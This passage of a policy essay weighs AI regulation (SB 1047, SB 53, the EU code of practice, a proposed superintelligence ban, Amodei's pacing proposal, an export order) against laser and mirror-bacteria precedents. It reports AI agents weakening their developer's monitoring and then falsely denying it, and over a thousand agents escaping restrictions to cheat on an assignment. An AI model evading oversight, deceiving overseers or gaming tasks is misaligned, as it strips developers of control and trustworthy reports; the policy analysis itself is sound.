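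A European rule that made companies measure and report automated AI research would probably pass the test in Pfizer, because METR's estimates and OpenAI's incidents give it a basis in evidence. Disagreement among experts would not make the risk hypothetical. A ban that relied on the risk of human extinction would be much harder to defend, because nobody has studied the last steps by which automated research could lead to extinction. Under the benzene test, an agency would also have to show that later models were different from Anthropic's mid-July models, since METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those was low.

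### Lasers that blind

Governments have sometimes agreed to restrict a technology before it harmed anybody. In October 1995, countries meeting in Vienna adopted a protocol that prohibits laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. It took effect in 1998, and more than 100 countries have joined.

Nobody doubted that such weapons could work. The eye's lens concentrates a laser beam on the retina and burns it, and laboratory accidents had already injured people this way. In 1995 a Chinese company was offering a portable blinding laser at arms fairs, and the US Army was developing one, which it cancelled that October. Blinding lasers were therefore a near-term practical possibility, and the protocol came just before armies would have started using them widely.

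The protocol also defines its target narrowly. It covers uncorrectable blindness that leaves a person with vision worse than 20/200, a standard eye doctors already used. It doesn't cover blindness as a side effect of lasers with another military purpose, such as measuring distances. Armies therefore kept the lasers they valued most and gave up a weapon they hadn't come to depend on. The protocol has no inspectors, but a government gains little by cheating.

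### Bacteria in mirror image

Mirror bacteria are much further from existing. Many molecules in living things can take two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands, and life uses almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Ireland (2026) notes in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that scientists warned against making such organisms as early as 1992.

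The danger comes from the same feature that makes mirror molecules useful as drugs. Enzymes and antibodies have to fit the molecules they act on, so they often fail on mirror forms, and a mirror drug can last longer in the body. A mirror bacterium might likewise escape the immune systems of people, animals and crops, along with the viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check. It would need food it could digest, but some bacteria live on light, carbon dioxide and minerals, none of which comes in a left-handed or right-handed form. A mirror version of these could feed itself almost anywhere there was light and water.

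In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in the journal Science, with a long technical report. According to slides from the National Academies, they hold that work on mirror molecules and ordinary synthetic cells should continue, but that nobody should create mirror bacteria "given current understanding". That qualification leaves room to change course if the danger proves exaggerated. Some of the 38 had wanted to build mirror life themselves. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded nearly $4 million for research aimed at building mirror cells, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

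These scientists were asking people to give up something nobody could do. *Mirror Life*, a March 2026 brief from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, says most experts expect mirror life to be at least a decade away, and Ireland estimates 10 to 30 years. Laboratories have built some of the parts, including mirror enzymes that copy mirror genetic material. But nobody can yet make a mirror version of the machinery that assembles a cell's proteins, and nobody has built even an ordinary cell from scratch. Given these large gaps, mirror life is at most a theoretical engineering possibility.

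The evidence of harm is also indirect, since there is no mirror bacterium to test, but it rests on well-studied biology. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety independently examined the original group's analysis and supported its key findings. That is close to the scientific evaluation that the European Commission and the court in Pfizer wanted, so a ban on making mirror bacteria would probably not count as purely hypothetical in Europe. An agency would find the benzene test much harder to meet, because it would have to show a significant risk from something that doesn't exist.

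Waiting for better evidence about mirror life is unusually dangerous. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) argues that there are few reliable warning signs to trigger a response, and that containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* says that it would probably be impossible to develop and deploy countermeasures for every species at risk. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reported in November that scientists may now be able to detect mirror life. Detection could help to enforce a ban, but it would come too late if the organism were already in the wild.

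### From a warning to a funding rule

The warning has led to action unusually quickly. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several US funders have confirmed they won't fund research aimed at creating mirror life. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium in 2025. On 20 July 2026, the United States Government (2026) prohibited federal funding for research that creates mirror organisms, as part of a policy on dangerous biological experiments.

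The policy treats deliberate attempts differently from accidental risks. It prohibits research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" a listed outcome, so a project to build a mirror bacterium loses its funding even if it would almost certainly fail. But research has "the potential" for such an outcome only if experts would call the likelihood non-trivial, which excludes results they consider "technically possible, but highly unlikely". This definition keeps bare possibility from restricting ordinary biology. The policy could be stricter about deliberate attempts because few legitimate projects would suffer.

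The policy is still only a condition on grants. The CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, points out that it doesn't outlaw all privately funded work. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years, which seriously threatens a university but not a company that takes no federal money. According to the policy, stopping all such research would need further legislation.

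The scientific dispute is now mostly about which research to restrict. A mirror version of the cell's protein-making machinery could produce useful drugs, but it would also remove one of the biggest obstacles to making a mirror cell. The original target was fairly precise. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) describes it as "replication-competent, self-sustaining, mirror-image bacteria". Banning only those bacteria would sacrifice very few benefits, but if governments also restrict the steps that lead to them, they sacrifice more and need better evidence that each step matters.

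### What the precedents had and AI claims often lack

Both precedents had a clear target, a harm that scientists could explain, and few benefits to give up. Mirror bacteria have one possible use, making mirror drugs, which The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* describes. But chemists can already make many mirror molecules without these bacteria, so the loss from not creating them is small.

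Many claims about AI have none of these features. "Superintelligence" has no agreed test comparable to the 20/200 vision threshold for blindness, and nobody can describe the whole path from a misbehaving model to human extinction. The biggest difference is that a halt would sacrifice more useful work, because the same model that might help design its successor also writes ordinary software. A government can ban blinding lasers and still allow laser rangefinders, but it can't yet remove only the dangerous abilities from a model.

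The claim about automated AI research is stronger than most. Such research has a workable definition and is much closer to existing than mirror bacteria are, and part of the mechanism for harm has already appeared in OpenAI's incidents. But people can monitor automated research for warning signs, whereas the first sign of harm from mirror bacteria might be the disaster itself, so the argument for a ban in advance is weaker for automated research.

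Some narrower AI rules would match both precedents quite well. For example, a government could forbid companies from giving an AI agent the means to change or switch off the system that monitors it. The rule is specific enough for an engineer to check compliance, OpenAI's incidents show how the failure happens, and hardly any useful work depends on an agent having that access. The rule wouldn't prevent every loss of control, just as the laser protocol didn't end blindness in war. But its supporters wouldn't have to persuade anyone that extinction is likely, or even that AI will ever do research alone.

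## Four disputes over binding AI rules

Politicians use looser terms than judges do when they argue about what AI could do. Disputes over binding AI rules have arisen since 2024 in California, the European Union, the US Congress and the Trump administration. The measures differ greatly in whom they cover and what they would require developers to do.

| Measure | Models covered | What the developer must do | Largest penalty |
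|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | Over 10²⁶ training operations, costing over $100 million | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, be able to shut the model down, pay for yearly audits | 10% of the cost of the training compute, then 30% for repeat violations |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Over 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for companies with revenue over $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents | $1 million per violation |
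| EU AI Act and its 2025 code of practice | In general, over 10²⁵ operations | Assess and reduce four systemic risks | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (2026 bill) | Over 10²⁵ operations for the pause, any system with a listed trait for the ban | Stop | 20 years in prison, or the end of the company |
| US export controls (June 2026) | Anthropic's two most advanced models | Withdraw them | 20 years in prison and $1 million, under export law generally |

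An operation is a single calculation, and outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The European Union and the sponsors of the superintelligence bill chose the same threshold, but a developer that crosses it has to assess some risks under the EU rules and would have to stop work under the bill.

### The California veto

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, wrote SB 1047 to prevent "critical harms". These were mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage caused by attacks with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks on vital infrastructure, or crimes by AI systems acting with little human oversight. The bill would have required developers to write a safety protocol before training a large model, and barred them from releasing the model if it posed an unreasonable risk of such a harm.

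The bill's supporters mostly argued from near-term practical possibility. In September 2024, more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies told Governor Gavin Newsom that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", and named biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure. "May" is epistemic, but "soon" limits the claim to the next few years, so people could later check it. Within days, OpenAI released its o1 model and rated its risk of helping with biological and similar weapons "medium", because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. OpenAI had rated its earlier models "low" in that category.

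Opponents wanted a standard closer to observed harm. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic congresswoman from California, complained that the bill was skewed towards hypothetical existential risks and neglected demonstrable ones such as misinformation and deepfakes. If "demonstrable" means that the harm has already happened, this standard is stricter than any of the four kinds of possibility, because a harm can be a practical possibility next year without ever having happened. Her complaint also misdescribes part of the bill, which covers cyberattacks that do $500 million of damage. People can worry about those without believing that AI might cause human extinction.

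The computer scientist Andrew Ng had a better objection. He compared a general AI model to an electric motor, which people can put in a blender or a guided bomb, and argued that the law should regulate uses instead of the technology. AI developers can't foresee everything customers will do. But unlike motor manufacturers, they find new abilities in their products after building them, and these could include giving advice on making weapons. That is a reason to require developers to look for such abilities.

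In August 2024 the legislature narrowed the bill so that the state could seek the main penalties only if harm had occurred or was imminent. Anthropic had asked for a similar change, and afterward told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The amendment weakened the "hypothetical" objection, because a company whose models never caused harm or created an imminent risk of it would have faced paperwork and audits but no large fine.

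Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his veto message, he agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, so he wasn't asking for proof of harm. He objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, regardless of whether anyone used them in risky settings, and that it wasn't "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems could do. That was a fair demand for evidence about the near term, though o1's rating already provided a little of that evidence.

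Newsom also warned that smaller, specialised models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". This is also a mere possibility argument, used against regulation. It has some support, because biological design tools are much smaller than chatbots. But it is a better reason to add those tools to the bill than to leave the largest models uncovered.

The claims about weapons and cyberattacks justified the burden on developers fairly well. Companies that spend over $100 million on a model can afford an audit, and the danger was near enough that developers were already testing for it. Less than eight months after the veto, Anthropic could no longer rule out that its newest model would significantly help people make biological weapons. The case was weaker for crimes committed by AI acting alone, because there was little evidence of them in 2024 outside contrived experiments.

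### Disclosure instead

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. One of its three leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047. In June 2025 the group rejected the idea that only observed harms count as evidence, and pointed out that we don't need to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would cause extensive harm. That prediction is reliable because physicists understand nuclear explosions very well. Nobody has an equally good theory of AI, so the group's recommendations mostly favored transparency and outside checks, which would produce better evidence.

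Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, exactly a year after the veto. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will "materially contribute to the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of these things:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
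- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade "the control of its frontier developer or user".

"Foreseeable" excludes harms that are only logically or physically possible, because somebody has to be able to describe how the harm would come about. But nobody has to show that a model could cause it today, so a theoretical engineering possibility can be enough if it comes with a causal path. That standard suits a law that mainly requires disclosure. Large developers have to publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new frontier model, and protect employees who raise concerns. They also have to summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. This duty matters most for automated AI research, which happens before the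 public sees a model.

Opponents said much less about hypothetical risks this time and more about the difficulty of complying with different state laws. This makes sense because a company that thinks catastrophe is very unlikely loses little by explaining why.

The law took effect on 1 January 2026, and a dispute in its first year showed how much compliance can depend on the wording of companies' own promises. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI treated as highly capable at hacking, without safeguards against misalignment that its framework required. OpenAI, which had written the framework and could change its wording, said it had complied. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only if a model could also act by itself over long periods.

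Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens someone's life. One kind of incident is a model deceiving its developer, outside a test, to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This might apply to the OpenAI agent that helped weaken the company's monitoring and then falsely denied it, but that depends on whether the episode showed such a risk, and the company makes the first judgement. The reports are confidential, and California's emergency office doesn't have to publish anonymous summaries until January 2027, so the public can't yet tell whether the system is catching many incidents.

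Newsom has since become less patient. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that in September he signed an executive order to speed up a California law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies. This would help with the main weakness of SB 53, which is that companies write their own promises, test their own models and decide which incidents are serious enough to report.

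### Loss of control in European law

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". These include actual and "reasonably foreseeable" effects on public health and safety, so European legislators also declined to wait for observed harm. The Act's preamble mentions models that copy themselves and difficulty keeping AI aligned with human intentions. The Act leaves the details to a code of practice.

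Independent experts drafted the code after consulting about a thousand participants. Their first draft, in November 2024, listed six systemic risks, with loss of control and the use of AI to automate AI research as separate items. The final version, of July 2025, lists four: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It includes automated research as one possible source of loss of control, which it describes as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

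The first draft included large-scale discrimination, but it was not among the four risks in the final version. In March 2025, several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that the drafters were making the assessment of risks to fundamental rights voluntary. They objected to the priority given to other risks, so they didn't need to show that loss of control was impossible.

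Uuk and colleagues take loss of control seriously, but they write that most existing analyses offer high-level arguments, speculative scenarios or studies of outside factors, with little systematic assessment of the evidence. Their own verdict of "weakly plausible" gives only weak support to the code's list. But it applies to only part of what the code covers, because they left out "passive" loss of control, in which people hand over more and more decisions until they can no longer follow what the AI is doing. A company that let AI run its research could lose control in this way even if no model resisted.

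People also use the term for events of very different sizes. Uuk and colleagues describe a scale from a 2025 paper by Stix and colleagues. It runs from "deviation", where the harm is small and easy to stop, through "bounded" loss of control, which is severe but temporary, to "strict" loss of control, which is severe and very hard to end. OpenAI's published incidents look like deviations. Someone who says loss of control has already happened means a deviation, and can be right along with someone who calls it speculative because they have the strict kind in mind.

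Uuk and colleagues think regulators should invest steadily in better tests, without dismissing the risk of loss of control, raising a short-term alarm, or taking resources from risks with stronger evidence. They also argue that regulators shouldn't demand the same evidence for every kind of risk, because loss of control involves more steps between cause and harm and so may look less well supported than an equally serious but simpler danger. This argument is reasonable when the duty is to test, but nobody should use it to support a ban. It would be dangerous as a general principle, because a frightening story would need less evidence the more complicated it was.

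Most of the code's requirements are proportionate to this evidence. Developers who follow it have to write scenarios for how they might lose control, test their models, bring in outside evaluators and send the results to the EU's AI Office. These steps cost little compared with training a frontier model, and they produce the missing evidence. But before selling the model, the developer also has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and nobody has a test that settles this for loss of control. Anthropic publishes more than most companies, yet its report did not satisfy METR on this point. A strict regulator could therefore keep nearly every leading model off the European market, while a lenient one could turn the assessment into a formality.

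Developers can choose whether to sign the code, but they must meet the duties in the Act either way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, complaining that the code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went beyond the Act. The duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not fine anybody for breaking them until 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to bring older models into line. The Commission has had its full powers for only four months, too short a time to judge how strict it will be.

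### A ban on whatever "could lead to" superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) on 23 September 2026. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill defines superintelligence as either AI that outperforms people at most kinds of mental work or AI that could plan and bring about humanity's destruction or loss of power. The bill would permanently ban building or deploying either kind.

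The bill would also immediately pause work on advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that they would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release.

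A third part of the bill bans "precursor" traits. The libertarian magazine Reason reports that the bill defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of them, even inside a company. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others include the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive people, or to change the system's own functions.

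People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Sanders and Casar's summary in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* compares these penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

The sponsors' evidence comes mostly from recent events. A 3 September press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, cites admissions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their AI had escaped human control and hacked into other companies' systems. The sponsors' main example is the Hugging Face incident, in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet and coordinated to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reports that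 the agents were looking for answers to an assignment.

This is strong evidence that today's agents can get around their developers' controls, and that developers can be slow to find out. But it doesn't show that anybody can build a superintelligence, or that one would be uncontrollable. Agents that cheat on an assignment need better containment whether or not anyone ever builds a superintelligence.

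The sponsors also quote promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their models became too dangerous to handle safely, and present the bill as a way to hold the companies to their word. This is a good answer to a company that says stopping is unthinkable. But the promises were conditional, and the bill's pause would begin at once for every developer over the threshold. Epoch AI, a research group, had counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵ operations by mid-2025, so the bill would drop that condition for many systems that nobody considers catastrophic.

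Some employees at AI companies support the bill. Fortune quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, an OpenAI safety researcher, as saying superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong". His statement supports research and monitoring, but it is not enough to support a permanent ban, because he names two outcomes without comparing them. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path. That is a personal estimate, and much higher than the 5% given by the median AI researcher in the 2023 survey. If it were right, a ban would be easy to justify, as would many other measures.

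### What the objectors want

Reason objects that the bill would ban systems for what they could do rather than for harm they had done, and that it would outlaw AI already in use. It quotes the sponsors' September press release, which says that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. The bill lists both traits. It is debatable whether AI that doubles the pace of progress "greatly" accelerates research, but the bill does not qualify "automate".

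That objection is largely right, and it gets stronger if we separate what a system can do from what it tends to do. Any good language model can deceive people, since it can bluff in a card game or play a liar in a story. A ban on systems that deceive their operators in ordinary use would cover far fewer systems. The phrase "could lead to" is similarly broad. On a generous reading, nearly every improvement in AI could lead to superintelligence, because each one makes the next a little easier. The list of six narrows what the phrase covers, but it doesn't require anyone to show how a trait would lead to superintelligence, or how soon.

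The sponsors might reply that they want to outlaw today's most advanced systems, since Casar called for an immediate ban on AI "too powerful to control". But Casar also says that the bill wouldn't pause all AI, and he is hopeful about medical breakthroughs. He and Sanders say in their summary that the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which sounds more like repairing systems than imprisoning engineers. A clearer bill would give developers time to remove such a capability and punish only those who refused.

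Reason also points out that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In criminal law, recklessness generally means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk. AI developers often can't predict which abilities training will produce, so anyone who trains a large model knows it might have a banned trait. Whether that makes them reckless would depend on how courts judged the risk, which is a concern when the penalty is as severe as 20 years in prison.

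Marcus (2026) raises different objections in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. He has long wanted an AI agency and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years. But he opposes a permanent ban by one country because he expects it to leave the United States behind. He also complains that the proposal focuses too much on hypothetical future risks and calls it naive about the difficulty of measuring AI. He was writing on the day of the announcement, before the full text was available.

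His point about measurement is serious. The September summary covered AI that could "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, whereas reports of the introduced bill describe a system that exceeds them. The change could matter a great deal, because "match" might have covered a product already on sale. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that the company's new model might qualify as artificial general intelligence. Even with "exceeds", people could disagree about whether to compare AI with an average adult or with the best specialist in each field.

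Marcus prefers Anthony Aguirre's wording, which would let developers build more capable general systems only after they had demonstrated "with high assurance" to an independent authority that they could control them. This restriction would be easier to lift than a permanent ban, because developers could end it with evidence, without another act of Congress. At first, though, it would be nearly as strict as a ban, even if it sounds more moderate. No developer can give high assurance about misalignment today, so the leading companies would have to pause until somebody invented better methods.

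Overall, the evidence does not justify the burden. The permanent ban on superintelligence would do little harm while nobody can build it, though it could do a great deal later. The pause is harder to justify, and the ban on precursor traits is the hardest, since it would take useful systems away from people because of where the technology might lead. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which wants Congress to confront superintelligence, praised the sponsors for taking it seriously but asked for "a more measured approach".

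Casar has since suggested a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, which he hopes some Republicans would support in the new Congress. It would fit the evidence better, because automated AI research is probably a near-term practical possibility, METR has measured part of it, and Casar described the restriction as lasting until people have better control of the situation. The bill would still need to define recursive self-improvement. *Reason* notes that the term appears only once in the Sanders-Casar bill, without a definition, yet Casar pointed to that bill when an interviewer asked how the narrower ban would work. According to Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time AI 2026* (2026), lawmakers often reuse legal definitions, so the Sanders-Casar bill's broad wording could easily end up in the narrower one.

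A better definition would separate AI that helps researchers from AI that makes their decisions for them. Congress could, for example, bar companies from letting AI choose, run and approve the training of its successor unless a named person had reviewed each step. Companies could keep most of the benefit of AI assistance. The rule might become a formality if people approved everything the AI proposed, so inspectors would have to check how often reviewers rejected its proposals.

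### Amodei's waiting period

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also wants binding rules, but of a different kind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically fast since about the summer and that companies must slow down so that risk prevention can keep up. His earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

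The proposal for a law came on 30 November, in Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, goes through its five principles:

1. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
2. They would have to accept testing and auditing.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's.
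4. A "speed limit" would apply to the use of AI to improve AI.
5. The government would help to pace the frontier, including by blocking training that was too risky.

The most original part is the speed limit, which would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This fills a gap left by rules that begin only shortly before public release.

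The wait would cost less than it seems to, because the company could go on using its previous model. Suppose research now runs at 1.9 times the old pace and the new model would raise that to 2.3 (the second figure is invented). A 90-day wait would then lose

(2.3 − 1.9) × 90 = 36

days of progress at the old pace. At the new pace, the company would need about 16 days to make that up. So the wait would set the company back by about two weeks while giving testers three months with the new model. It is a good rule for finding problems and a weak one for slowing AI down.

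Parekh (2026), in *AI*, points out that Anthropic has started a voluntary version with a wait of 14 days, much shorter than Amodei wants the law to require. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, until January. This shows that Amodei is willing to give something up, though a law should not be modelled on what one company can manage.

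The strongest criticism is that all this is too little. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls the essay a step in the right direction but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and therefore probably an agreement with China. The project wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate. Its forecasters estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days.

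Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because "it is possible to build AI safely". That is also a possibility claim, and it needs the same tests as the frightening ones. Hardly anyone doubts that safe AI is physically possible. To justify carrying on, Amodei needs the near-term practical kind, which means that today's companies can make much stronger models safe with methods they will have in time. Lifland and colleagues deny this. They don't think people are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence. Neither side can prove its case, but METR's low opinion of the current evidence counts against Amodei's confidence. (He does say that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.)

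The case for the first four principles doesn't depend on who is right. They require companies to provide information and to wait briefly, and they respond to something METR has already measured at Anthropic. Blocking a training run is a heavier measure, and its fairness depends on the evidence officials would need. Officials who could block a run because nobody had ruled out a catastrophe could block every run, but if they had to point to a failed test or a missing safeguard, the developer would know what to fix. Amodei also emphasises that the risk depends on choices. That is a good reason to prefer rules that make companies behave better, but it doesn't show that these rules would be enough.

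### Two models withdrawn for 19 days

The Commerce Department's export-control order of 12 June 2026 made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. It was quicker and more forceful than anything California or the EU has tried. The order applied to particular models that already existed, so nobody had to argue about what AI might become. There was reason to act so suddenly only if the danger from those models was a near-term practical possibility.

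Export controls are meant to protect national security and foreign policy, so they have to be justified by a danger of that sort. Whether this order was justified depends on which danger it addressed and how strong the evidence was. An emergency order would be justified if a model reliably helped untrained people break into power stations, but probably not if it had only scored somewhat higher than its predecessor on a hacking test, especially if rivals were about to sell something similar. The administration was still keeping its testing framework secret in early November, so outsiders can't tell which standard the two models failed to meet, or what changed in the 19 days before they returned.

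The critics in this dispute mainly want a known standard and reasons that people can check. An earlier export rule met part of that demand. In January 2025 the Biden administration published controls on the weights of the most powerful closed models, with a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, and companies could read the rule and argue against it. The Trump administration rescinded it that May.

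Judges are unlikely to supply the missing scrutiny. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts these decisions from the usual requirements for public comment and the usual way of challenging an agency's reasoning in court, although a company can still raise constitutional objections. An agency has to show a significant risk before it can limit benzene in factories, but the Commerce Department can pull an AI model without making a comparable case in public.

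The burden was fairly modest. Anthropic and its customers lost the use of two models for under three weeks, which is far less disruptive than a ban. A short emergency order can be sensible when officials have alarming but incomplete evidence. The officials who evacuated people around Mount Pinatubo also acted before they could be certain, but they were following alert levels set in advance.

Some secrecy is also reasonable, since a full account of what a model can do might help attackers. The government could still publish the kind of danger, who could have exploited it, and how much better they did with the model than without it. Anthropic did something similar in 2025, when it published a figure for how much Claude Opus 4 helped people plan a biological attack. This let the public see why stronger safeguards were necessary without revealing how to make a weapon. If emergency orders expired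 after 30 days unless the government published such a summary, the June order would still have remained in force for its full 19 days.
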